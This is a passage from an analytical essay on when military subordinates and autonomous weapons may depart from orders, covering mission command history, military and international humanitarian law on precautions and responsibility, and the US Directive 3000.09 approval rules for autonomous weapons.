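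Who can approve a change depends heavily on whether the commander has already considered it. Moving the evacuation to the ferry pier would be a big change, but the commander considered it during planning, so a chief of staff with delegated authority could order it. Army manuals call this an execution decision. An adjustment decision responds to something the order did not anticipate, and commanders normally reserve those for themselves. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staff officers, makes the same distinction. The Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* has since announced a newer edition of FM 5-0.

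The manuals give no general figure for "acceptable limits". Being fifteen minutes off schedule may not matter for a bus but could be disastrous for a helicopter that has to cross a beach just after the artillery stops firing. Planners have to work out each limit from what depends on that part of the plan.

When something unforeseen happens, staff officers often have no time for a full planning process. They compare the situation with the order, work out what kind of decision is needed, sketch a course of action, check that it would work and put it into effect. The U.S. Army accepts that they may do much of this in their heads, and it prefers a quick, workable answer to the best one delivered late.

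Some parts of an order are easier to change than others. A new course of action may change the concept of operations, the general scheme for carrying out the mission, but it must conform to the commander's intent. Under the 2010 manual, commanders change the mission itself only as a last resort, and even then they must serve the higher commander's intent. They normally do not try to return to the original plan after an unforeseen event. *FM 3-0*, an older U.S. Army operations manual, describes a plan as "a framework from which to adapt, not a script".

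Commanders can be too quick to depart from a plan. The U.S. Army warned in 2012 against giving up a good plan too soon and against persisting too long with a failing one. If the evacuation commander moved the pick-up point every time a crowd gathered, the passengers might never find it.

### Three cases

On the night of 9–10 July 1943, about 3,400 American paratroopers jumped into Sicily to form a buffer ahead of the Seventh Army's beach landing. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. According to the U.S. Army, small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found nearby, cut communications lines and set up roadblocks. Some German reports put their strength at ten times the real figure.

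Almost none of this followed the plan, but it was within what their commanders wanted. The paratroopers could also serve the purpose unusually easily from the wrong place, since an ambush on almost any road behind the beaches could delay troops heading for the landing. Paratroopers ordered to capture one particular bridge intact would have had far fewer useful things to do 30 kilometres from it.

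The Army manual cites a 2016 article on We Are the Mighty, a popular military website, as the source for its account. That account attributes the operation's success largely to these small groups, which probably overstates their role, since naval guns also did much to break up the counterattacks near the beaches.

The manual's other example is Corporal Alvin York, who took part in an attack in the Argonne forest in France on 8 October 1918. German machine guns had stopped the advance, and York's party of 17 Americans went to get behind them. They captured about 70 Germans, but then a machine gun on a nearby hill killed six of the party and wounded three. York, the highest-ranking soldier still unhurt, took charge of the other seven without waiting for anyone to appoint him, attacked the gun and eventually brought back 132 prisoners. He had no need to reinterpret his task, which still made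 sense, but he had lost the people who were supposed to direct him.

Armies fill their manuals with cases that turned out well, but the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, in which the Prussians put their method into practice, also produced a case that did not turn out well. Moltke wanted to bring his armies together along the river Saar before fighting a major battle. General Karl von Steinmetz, the 73-year-old commander of the First Army, disliked his orders and marched south onto roads that the Second Army needed.

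On 6 August one of Steinmetz's divisional commanders, General Georg von Kameke, reached Saarbrücken, saw French troops on the heights of Spicheren and took them for a rearguard. His corps commander left the decision to him, and Kameke attacked. A whole French corps was on the hills. Other Prussian units heard the guns and marched to help without waiting for orders, and the French withdrew that evening. The Prussians lost nearly 5,000 men and the French about 4,000. Moltke also lost his chance to trap the French on the Saar.

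Kameke could reasonably have believed that driving off a rearguard was what his superiors wanted. He was wrong about the enemy's strength, and he knew too little about Moltke's timing to judge what an early battle would do to the wider plan. The officers who came to his rescue were also using their initiative, so it is hard to say whether stricter obedience from everyone would have helped the Prussians that day, though they would probably have done better if Steinmetz had kept to his assigned roads.

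### What the permission rests on

Commanders give more freedom to subordinates whose competence they have seen for themselves, which is one reason the U.S. Army emphasizes realistic training so heavily. During exercises, a captain can let a lieutenant try a poor solution and step in only to prevent a serious problem. This gives the lieutenant practice in making decisions and shows the captain how the lieutenant thinks.

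Subordinates also need to have a good deal of knowledge in common with the commander. Shared doctrine and vocabulary help, because the person writing an order and the person reading it then understand terms such as "secure" and "seize" in the same way. This lets units that have only just met work together, but they still have to keep talking, because their shared understanding of a battle goes out of date quickly. Kameke's attack shows what can happen when a subordinate's understanding is outdated or incomplete.

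Commanders need to trust subordinates to use their freedom sensibly, and subordinates need to trust commanders to support them afterwards. The U.S. Army says that people build trust over time through shared experience. But it acknowledges that in a large war, units move between headquarters so often that commanders have to assume basic competence in people they have never worked with.

Someone also has to answer for the result. A lieutenant who moves the platoon to the canal road answers to the company commander for that decision. The company commander answers to the battalion commander for what the platoon did, including any mistakes the lieutenant made. This gives commanders a reason to be careful about whom they trust and to check on them. The lieutenant can also explain afterwards what the situation looked like from the bridge, which can help the company commander decide how much freedom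 to give next time.

### Whether armies mean it

Critics inside and outside the US Army have long complained that it praises initiative but punishes people who use it, or at least those whose initiative goes badly. Officers compete for promotion, and one poor report can damage a career, so asking permission is often safer. Departing from an order can also be an offence.

Junior leaders may also get little practice at making decisions. Leonard Wong of the Army War College found in *Stifled Innovation?* (2002) that company commanders had 297 days of mandatory training to fit into 256 available days. His figures are old, and they measure training load rather than punishment. But a captain who can't fit in all the required training has little room to try anything else.

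The U.S. Army's own wording gives the critics some support. The Army asks commanders to accept subordinates' good-faith mistakes "in training, before the unit is committed to combat". It also says subordinates should learn to expect their commander's backing, but it does not explicitly extend the same tolerance to mistakes in war. The Army's 1941 field manual was blunter, warning soldiers of every rank that they would face harsher criticism for doing nothing than for an error of judgement.

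Defenders of mission command reply that it never gave leaders immunity. They argue that a leader who ignores a boundary and gets people killed should answer for it, and that an army that stopped holding such leaders to account would soon become reluctant to delegate. In their view, superiors should judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the leader knew at the time. This standard is fair but hard to apply, because reviewers know how the decision turned out. A lieutenant who has seen a colleague lose a command over a reasonable mistake may well keep asking for instructions instead of acting.

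The Prussians treated the two generals at Spicheren differently. Steinmetz lost his command in September 1870, after costly attacks at Gravelotte and repeated quarrels with his superiors. Kameke, who had started the battle at Spicheren, became Prussia's minister of war in 1873.

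## What the law says about departures from orders and plans

Steinmetz lost his command, but Prussia did not put him on trial. Armed forces can try people for disobeying a lawful order, which is a crime under military law. They can also try people for obeying an order that was plainly illegal.

### Obeying orders and refusing them

American service members who wilfully disobey a superior officer's lawful command can go to prison, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. Failing to follow an order without open defiance and neglecting one's duties are separate offences. In Britain, the maximum sentence for disobeying a lawful command is ten years, and prosecutors have to show that the person disobeyed intentionally or recklessly.

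Whether someone disobeyed depends largely on what the order said. The marine lieutenant who left the collapsed bridge for the canal road did not disobey, because the company commander's intent covered protecting the buses. If the bridge had still been standing and the commander had said to stay there whatever happened on the other roads, the same move would probably have been an offence, even if it saved the convoy.

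A machine has no legal duty to obey, so it cannot commit the offence of disobeying an order. If the search aircraft flies east after its commander ordered it to circle and wait, investigators have to look for a person who did something wrong. An operator who skipped a check and loaded the wrong instructions may have neglected a duty. If everyone did their work properly and the aircraft departed from its orders because of a software fault that no test had revealed, nobody disobeyed an order.

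American courts-martial normally infer that a military order is lawful, so a soldier who doubts an order and refuses it risks being wrong. The inference does not extend to obviously criminal orders, which soldiers have a duty to refuse.

The best-known statement of that duty comes from an Israeli case. On 29 October 1956, the day Israel went to war with Egypt, commanders brought forward the curfew in several Arab villages to five in the afternoon. Many villagers were out at work and had not heard about the change. Major Shmuel Malinki of the border police told his officers to shoot anyone found outside after that hour, including people on their way home. At Kafr Qasim, his men killed close to fifty villagers. Most of the other platoon commanders, who had the same orders, let latecomers through. A military court convicted eight of the men involved, and Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly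 unlawful order has something like a black flag flying over it.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, acting on orders excuses a war crime only if the person had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A gunner whose headquarters orders fire on a warehouse, and who has no way of knowing that it is full of refugees, may therefore have a defence, but the officer who gave the order knowing about the refugees does not.

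### Rules of engagement and the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), which Americans usually call the law of war, governs how people conduct armed conflict. Rules of engagement must comply with IHL, but they are often stricter because commanders also use them to pursue policy. Someone can break one without breaking the other.

In the evacuation, a pilot who bombs the missile battery without the regional commander's approval breaks the rules of engagement and may start the battle that Washington hoped to avoid. If no civilians or other protected people are near the battery, the attack still complies with IHL, because the battery is a lawful target.

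Suppose the pilot has every required approval, but three buses full of families stop beside the launchers. The attack might now kill so many civilians that IHL forbids it, and a commander's approval cannot make such an attack lawful.

Investigators need to check separately whether an autonomous weapon followed its orders and whether its attack breached international humanitarian law (IHL), as they would for a soldier. A weapon that leaves its assigned area and destroys an enemy tank in open desert has deviated without authorisation, but probably without any breach of IHL. If it stays inside the area and hits an ambulance, the breach may be serious even though the weapon kept to every limit its commander set.

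### What attackers have to check

The main list of precautions is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, roughly something whose destruction would give a definite military advantage. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and when several targets would give a similar advantage, they must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. The rule of proportionality forbids them to launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must give an effective warning of an attack that may affect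 civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. They must also call off or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that they are aiming at something other than a military objective, that the target has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

For the launcher on the coast road, this might mean watching the drone's video for another minute, using a smaller bomb, and waiting until the truck has passed a petrol station. "Feasible" means practicable given the humanitarian and military circumstances. If the launcher is about to fire at the evacuation ships, another ten minutes of watching may not be feasible.

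The treaty does not state how sure attackers must be that a target is lawful. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reviews military manuals and finds that national standards vary. Norway requires it to be more likely than not that the target is lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, while the United States requires a good-faith belief that goes beyond speculation. Two allies that buy the same weapon may therefore need to set it to require different levels of confidence before it attacks.

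Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target legally counts as a military objective, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one that was checked. In a planned strike, analysts do most of this at headquarters, and the crew completes it by recognising the target just before the attack. Danish and Norwegian manuals require forces to keep reassessing a target on an approved list until they attack it.

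Because of that last task, a delay can matter legally as well as tactically. If a missile arrives late and a different truck is at the coordinates, nobody will have verified that truck as a target.

### Stopping force and extending it

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack can require people to depart from an order by holding back, but it never requires them to attack something else. Nor does it permit a pilot who has called off one attack to make another.

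Suppose a weapon is diving on a launcher when a bus pulls up beside the target, and the weapon breaks off its attack. This departs from the plan, but if the expected harm to civilians would have been excessive, nobody could lawfully have ordered the weapon to continue. If the weapon then turns towards a second launcher two kilometres away, the reasons for sparing the bus do not justify the new attack. Someone must have given engagement authority that covers the second launcher, and the attackers must verify that target and consider who is near it.

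Self-defence is the usual justification for using force without waiting for permission, but people can invoke it wrongly. In April 2002, an American F-16 pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar in Afghanistan and asked to fire his cannon. A controller told him to hold fire, but Schmidt soon said he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb. The gunfire came from Canadian soldiers training on a range, and the bomb killed four of them and wounded eight. The Air Force dropped its manslaughter charges, but in 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. International humanitarian law played little part in the case because it does not generally protect soldiers from mistakes by their own side, so the outcome depended on Schmidt's orders and his claim of self-defence.

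A weapon's owner can sometimes set whether it may switch targets. Sari discusses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by comparing its camera image with a learned description. In normal use, an operator assigns it a particular target before release. Its manufacturer, Rafael, told reporters in 2019 that the user's policy and rules of engagement would determine whether the bomb might attack another target if it could not find the assigned one. Rafael described automatic selection of a second target as a possible future upgrade. A commander who approves a strike with such a bomb should therefore ask how it is set.

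A machine is often on safe legal ground when it stops, but not always, and stopping can get people killed. In a hypothetical case, a militia machine gun on the roof of a block of flats is firing at a platoon of marines on the quay, and an armed drone has orders to destroy the gun. The drone's software detects people on the floor below and breaks off the attack, and two marines die before another aircraft arrives.

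Whether the law required the drone to stop depends on what the attackers could expect at the time. Many governments count the safety of their own troops as part of the military advantage. If two or three civilians were at risk and the gun was about to overwhelm the platoon, the attack may well have been lawful. If so, Article 57 did not require the drone to abort, and it failed to carry out a lawful order. If thirty families were sheltering under the roof, the harm could be excessive even counting the marines' safety, and the drone would then have had to stop.

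Danger to friendly troops also affects how long attackers have to keep checking. Sari notes that under New Zealand's manual, commanders should consider the risk to their force of gathering more information. Marines under fire may have to decide with a poor view of the roof. But if they can see that the supposed gunner is a child holding a broom handle, their own danger does not allow them to fire at the child.

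Engineers could avoid these judgements by making a weapon disengage whenever it detects a civilian or a civilian object nearby. Sari thinks this would severely limit what the weapon could do. The design would suit hunting for radars in a desert much better than supporting marines in a city. Commanders may still prefer this design, since rules of engagement can require more restraint than IHL does. But they should tell the marines that the drone may leave them without support.

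Aborting a strike can also move the danger somewhere else. A missile already fired from an aircraft has to come down somewhere, so a crew steering it away from a bus needs to know of empty ground within reach. If the only alternative is a crowded market, continuing towards the original target may kill fewer people.

#### When an attack becomes impossible to stop

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American crew fired a guided weapon at a railway bridge near Grdelica in Serbia from several miles away. A passenger train came on to the bridge moments before the weapon hit. The crew aimed a second one at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted that the bridge was a lawful target and recommended no investigation of the incident. Its members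 disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless.

The crew had almost no time to save the train from the first weapon, but they had to make a new decision before firing the second. If one autonomous weapon carried both warheads, its software might make that later decision within a second or two, with nobody watching.

Article 57 also leaves some doubt about who the danger must be apparent to. A weapon's camera may clearly show a train on a bridge while its software checks only the shape of the bridge. An attacker should not benefit from choosing not to look, and the duties to verify targets and take constant care to spare civilians make it hard to argue that the danger was not apparent because nobody looked. But those duties do not clearly require a person to watch every image.

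The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that designers should let users monitor an autonomous weapon and switch it off in time, or, if that is impossible, make the weapon able to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC also argues that attackers cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying their weapon was too fast to supervise. If they could feasibly have used a slower weapon that a person could stop, the law may have required them to do so.

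Some governments object that a general duty of supervision could make many ordinary missiles unlawful, because crews cannot recall them after launch. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, record both this objection and the argument that machines may take some precautions better than people, for example in air defence. The objection is strong for a missile that flies for 30 seconds but weaker for a weapon that searches a road for three hours, because far more can change below it and its operators would have more time to intervene.

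### How much one judgement can cover

Suppose the commander of the evacuation force sends six loitering munitions to hunt for missile launchers along the coast road. These are small aircraft that circle until they find a target, then dive into it. The commander studies the road at noon, orders the launch and has no control over the weapons after that. They may strike at any time until three o'clock. It is unclear whether the commander's judgement at noon can cover all six possible strikes.

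Article 57 and many related rules apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". As Boulanin and colleagues point out, the definition does not specify when an attack begins or ends.

The ICRC counts a separate attack each time a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, even if the weapon fires several shots. It treats each attack as starting when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander launched up to six attacks at noon and had to be satisfied then that any strike would be lawful, wherever it fell on the road and whatever triggered it. The commander also had to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, such as schools closing at two. The ICRC supports this view by pointing to the rules on landmines, under which several duties that usually apply to an attack apply when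 soldiers lay the mine.

In 2019 the United States suggested a broader approach, telling other governments that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating one might not be an attack. All six strikes could then count as one attack on the militia's missile force, and their advantage would be assessed as a whole. This resembles how staffs plan, but it could let a commander use a big success in one place to justify serious civilian harm in another.

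On a much narrower reading, an attack begins only when a weapon releases force against a target it has selected. The six strikes would then be six separate attacks, each starting between noon and three. If the law also required a person to make a new judgement for each attack, the commander could not use the weapons without supervision. Sari cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who observes that counting every firing as an attack would essentially rule out autonomous systems.

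Boulanin and colleagues suggest two ways to decide when an attack starts. Lawyers could ask when someone first comes into direct danger, which might be when the weapon selects that person, identifies them as a possible target, or begins searching the area where they are. They could also look for the human act that sets off the attack, which for an autonomous weapon would probably be activation. An exception might apply if operators activate the weapon far away and it starts searching only when it reaches the road.

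It is also unclear whether an attack ends when the weapon runs out of ammunition, when it stops searching or when it shuts down. If the commander sends a new target description, that may start a new attack and require a new legal assessment, while pausing the search to let a convoy of refugees pass might not. Even a small software update during a mission could therefore end the period that the original assessment covered.

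In a related dispute over proportionality, several governments, including Britain, France and Germany, say that military advantage must be judged from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts that linked strikes can contribute to a shared advantage, such as the destruction of several radars in one air-defence network. But it insists that the attack must have defined limits and that unrelated strikes must be assessed separately. Additional Protocol I also forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. Six launchers directed by one headquarters might count as a linked group, but six unrelated militia vehicles in different streets would not.

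Sari thinks activation is the wrong time to complete most of these duties. The law concerns the particular objects under attack, but at noon the commander has only approved a class of target and set how closely an object must match it. Someone or something still has to verify the vehicle on the road at half past one.

In Sari's view, the weapon itself can do some of that verification. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, does this in a limited way. People decide beforehand which kinds of radar count as hostile and store those radars' signals in a library. The Harpy searches an area, compares the signals it receives with the library and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off. This safeguard does not protect a family living next to a radar that keeps transmitting.

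The ICRC allows machines to perform technical tasks but holds that people must make legal judgements, including whether an attack is lawful. Sari replies that technical tasks and legal judgements overlap, since matching a signal to a library is part of verifying the target. The ICRC does not claim that no weapon that chooses its own targets could comply, which would follow if people had to complete all the legal work before activation.

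The ICRC could answer that attackers have to do only what is feasible, so a commander who checked everything possible at noon might have met the duty without knowing which truck would come along. But the weapon's own check at half past one is also feasible, and it would be odd to leave it out of the assessment. Sari seems right that verification continues after launch, but that does not show that the weapon does it well enough. Sari also agrees that people should do the checking where that is feasible and they would be more reliable.

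Proportionality is harder still, because nobody can estimate the civilian harm from hitting a launcher without knowing where it is and who is nearby. Sari sees three possibilities. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person for a decision, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk. Waiting for a person takes time and needs a working link, and few experts think today's software can weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Under the third option, the weapon could probably attack launchers only on empty stretches of the coast road.

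In practice, the positions are closer than they sound, because all of them imply that a commander who cannot foresee what the six weapons may do should not launch them. The ICRC wants governments to turn this principle into treaty limits on targets, area and duration. The disagreement matters most when something unexpected happens after launch because, according to Sari, the attackers still have verification duties whether or not a person remains involved.

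### When the state has to answer

If one of the six weapons leaves the coast road and hits a van in a neighbouring village, the government could not usually avoid responsibility by saying that nobody authorised the weapon to go there.

The United Nations' International Law Commission set out the general rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of an organ, such as its armed forces, acting in an official capacity, "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

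The International Court of Justice applied this rule to Uganda in 2005. Ugandan soldiers had killed and tortured civilians and looted in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court held that Uganda was responsible even if the soldiers had acted against instructions or exceeded their authority. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million. If states could avoid responsibility by showing that their soldiers had broken orders, they would have a strong incentive to write strict orders and enforce them badly.

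Neither article mentions machines. Boulanin and colleagues note that governments have not settled whether a weapon can exercise any of a state's legal powers or duties. This question may not matter much in the case of the van, since members of the armed forces launched the weapon and the state is responsible for what they did.

An act can be attributed to the state without being unlawful. Some rules depend very little on how careful anyone was. If the unarmed search aircraft strays across a border, it will normally violate the neighbour's airspace, however well its crew prepared the flight. But many of the rules on precautions require reasonable efforts rather than a particular result. If the attackers did everything feasible and the weapon hit the van because of a fault that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the state may not have broken those rules.

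Boulanin and colleagues worry that a government could exploit this by calling the strike an accident, or by admitting that it broke a rule but claiming *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible. That defence fails if the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation or if it had accepted the risk. A government that launched the weapons despite test reports of them straying would have trouble using this defence.

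Some legal scholars would therefore make states pay for harm from autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. This would help the van driver's family, who may never see the test reports. It might also encourage states to use such weapons in more controlled places. But it would be a new rule, and a state that paid under it would not necessarily have broken the law.

### Commanders and reckless launches

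Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of war crimes that their subordinates committed. The statute of the International Criminal Court applies it to military commanders who had effective control of their forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power, including preventing the crimes and reporting them for investigation. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

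Proving that a commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes is hard even when every subordinate is human. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, over murder, rape and pillaging by his troops in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, finding among other things that the trial judges had not properly considered how much a commander could do about troops in another country.

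Command responsibility has a more basic problem with machines, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A loitering munition cannot intend to kill a civilian or know that someone is surrendering, so it cannot commit a war crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Effective control also normally depends on people who understand orders and can choose to obey them. A commander controls a munition through its settings, and may be unable to change them after launch.

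Command responsibility still applies when people use autonomous weapons. If a lieutenant deliberately sets one to attack ambulances and the colonel finds out but does nothing, the colonel's position is much the same as if the lieutenant had used a rifle.

Others think that commanders' ordinary responsibility for their decisions is enough. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux concludes that commanders should answer for the missions they authorise, including unintended engagements. Deveraux also wants standard procedures for reporting and investigating these incidents, and suggests a database like the one the US military uses for aviation accidents.

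This is a sensible way to allocate responsibility within an army, but a commander who has to answer for an incident has not necessarily committed a crime. The army can reprimand or remove an officer for poor judgement, but a prosecutor has to prove a particular state of mind. It is disputed whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Recklessness means that someone knew of a serious risk and unreasonably took it.

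Additional Protocol I refers to people who "wilfully" attack civilians. In 2003, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of General Stanislav Galić that "wilfully" includes recklessness. The International Criminal Court generally requires the higher standard of intent and knowledge. Boulanin and colleagues report that governments have long disagreed about whether recklessness is enough, and that excluding it would leave commanders more room to take risks with autonomous weapons. They expect most unlawful harm from these weapons to come from inadequate precautions rather than from a decision to kill civilians, so the question would arise often.

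National military law can fill part of the gap, because ordinary discipline can reach people whom war crimes law may miss. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building seized by the Taliban. The charity telephoned US forces about 12 minutes after the firing began, but headquarters did not realise the mistake until the attack was over. US investigators found that some personnel had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Many of the victims' relatives and colleagues thought the punishments were far too light.

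The argument that ordinary liability is enough is strongest when commanders knew about the danger. Suppose investigators find that the weapon hit the van because it misclassified a roof rack as a missile tube. The commander may have had no reason to expect that. But if the commander launches five more the next day without changing the settings or keeping them away from the village, and one hits another van, the decision to launch looks reckless. A prosecutor could then charge the commander with manslaughter or dereliction of duty without treating the weapon as a subordinate.

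It works less well when no single person knew enough. A technician may know that the weapon confuses roof racks with missile tubes, while a planner knows that families are fleeing along the coast road in loaded vans. If neither tells the commander, each of the three may have made a decision that looks reasonable on its own. Boulanin and colleagues suggest keeping a record of who decided what, and fitting weapons with recorders for their sensor data and decisions. These records could help investigators tell whether someone ignored a warning or nobody passed it on.

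Prosecuting the designers would be harder, because they may have done their work years before the war began and without intending to help anyone commit a crime. A designer who hid the roof-rack problem from the army could face charges under ordinary criminal law, but one who reported it in a test document that nobody at headquarters read probably would not.

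## What a weapon's own approval covers, and when a new one is needed

In the United States, senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before the armed forces can use them, and a test report like the one about roof racks should influence their decision. This requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy that sorts weapons into autonomous and semi-autonomous ones. The officials approve a design and the uses its makers intend. Their decision limits what commanders can authorise, because commanders must use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval.

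### Two reviews

The Department of Defense requires one review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before development. The same officials must approve it before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

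"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, whatever it is called. If the evacuation force takes six experimental loitering munitions to the harbour to hunt real launchers, it is fielding them, even if the manufacturer describes them as prototypes.

At the development stage, the officials may have little to review except drawings and plans. They check that the design would let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They also check that the weapon would finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended or, if it could not, would stop or wait for operator input before continuing. Finally, they consider the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans, and a preliminary legal review.

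Approval to field a weapon requires evidence that testers have assessed it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something nobody intended. Operators must have adequate training and an interface they can understand, lawyers must have finished their review, and somebody must be watching for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

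A weapon can be approved even if it sometimes fails. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The officials could therefore approve the weapon that confuses roof racks with missile tubes, if they judged the error rare enough and kept the weapon away from roads full of vans. The commander would then have to know about that restriction.

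### Weapons that do not need senior review

Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment, not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting equipment
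- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment

Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and approval through the ordinary procurement system.

*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) goes through the directive almost line by line. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted the original version in 2012. He notes that a weapon with an autonomous mode is not exempt from review just because it also has a semi-autonomous one. Patriot, the Army's air defence system, and Aegis, the Navy's, both have several modes with different amounts of autonomy. Such weapons must qualify under another exemption or go through the review.

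Scharre also found it odd that the exemption for defending uncrewed craft does not require the weapon to be intercepting a sudden or massed attack, as the exemption for crewed craft does. A supervised gun protecting a robot boat may therefore have somewhat more freedom than one protecting a destroyer. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

Until 2023, a weapon could move through the procurement system without anyone asking whether it needed senior review. Programme staff now have to document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise them but doesn't make the decision.

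The exemptions depend on how people use a weapon as well as how engineers built it. US operational commanders, such as the regional commander in the evacuation, need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption or to have it modified to work that way. Even a four-star general, who can order a supervised gun to defend a different ship, needs that approval before ordering it to find and attack trucks on its own.

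If the military need is urgent, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second most senior civilian, to waive the review. The waiver clause sets no expiry date and does not require a review afterwards. The evacuation commander might therefore receive an unreviewed munition within days, but would still need engagement authority to use it.

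### When a changed weapon needs a new approval

Engineers usually keep modifying a weapon after it enters service. The 2023 directive therefore includes a rule on which changes an existing approval covers, which Scharre calls "a particularly consequential addition".

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review, before formal development and again before fielding, if any of these "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon:

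- its system algorithms
- its intended mission sets
- its intended operational environments
- its intended target sets
- the adversarial countermeasures that its developers expect

The difference must be enough that the weapon would "fall outside the scope of what was previously approved" in the senior review.

This last condition makes the rule partly circular, because a change is substantial if it goes beyond what the old approval covered. If the officials approved a munition "for use against mobile missile launchers in sparsely populated desert", using it on a coast road is plainly outside that approval. If they approved it "for use against enemy ground vehicles", the programme office could argue that the move is not a substantial change. Programme staff therefore have a reason to ask for broad wording, which the officials have a reason to resist.

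Each new version should be compared with the weapon that officials approved, not with the previous version. This matters for software because twenty small updates might add up to a weapon that attacks things the approved version would have ignored. The rule as written would cover that change, but it works only if somebody keeps a good description of the approved version and compares new versions with it.

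Almost everything on the list concerns what people intend or expect. If an approved munition drifts from the desert into a town by itself, nobody has created a new variant, and this does not in itself require another senior review. The drift may be an unauthorised deviation. It is also evidence that the tests missed something, which could lead to more testing or to changes to the software, which might then need approval.

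### Example: moving a ship's gun ashore

Suppose militia rockets start landing near the quay during the evacuation. The commander has sailors take a close-in gun off a ship and set it up beside the passenger terminal, where marines supervise it and can stop it. The gun shoots only at incoming rockets.

The gun had probably never needed senior review, because it was supervised and was defending a crewed ship against sudden attacks. The rule on substantial differences therefore doesn't help, as there is no earlier approval to compare the new use with. The new use would need review only if it were not exempt too, and it probably is exempt, since the exemption covers the static defence of an installation with people in it.

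The gun could still be dangerous in a city, where shells that miss can fall on people rather than into the sea. When American forces put a version of the Navy's Close-In Weapon System on land in Iraq in the 2000s, they gave it shells that destroy themselves in the air. To address this risk, the directive requires the services to watch for changes in a weapon's environment that call for more testing.

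Two nights later, the commander wants the gun to fire at any truck that approaches the terminal after dark. A truck on a road isn't necessarily attacking anyone, so this use is no longer defence against a sudden or massed attack. The marines also want to leave the gun running while they sleep, when nobody would be supervising it. Either change first needs senior approval or a waiver.

Now suppose the Navy had a different gun that worked without supervision, and the officials had approved it for ships far from land. A harbour version would compare like this:

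| What the rule compares | Approved version | Harbour version |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Treats any fast object diving at the ship as a threat | Has to separate rockets from helicopters and birds |
| Missions | Protecting one ship | Protecting a terminal and the people queuing outside it |
| Environments | Open sea, with little air traffic | A city, with evacuation flights overhead |
| Targets | Anti-ship missiles | Rockets, mortar shells and small drones |
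| Expected countermeasures | Missiles that weave or jam radar | Cheap decoys, and drones that look like civilian ones |

The change of environment alone would probably require a new review. Over the open sea, almost nothing except a missile dives at a ship at high speed, so the approved version could be safe without being good at telling objects apart. It would need to be good at this to be safe above a harbour. But moving the approved gun from a ship in the Pacific to a similar ship in the Atlantic would probably not require a new review, although testers might want to check it in colder weather.

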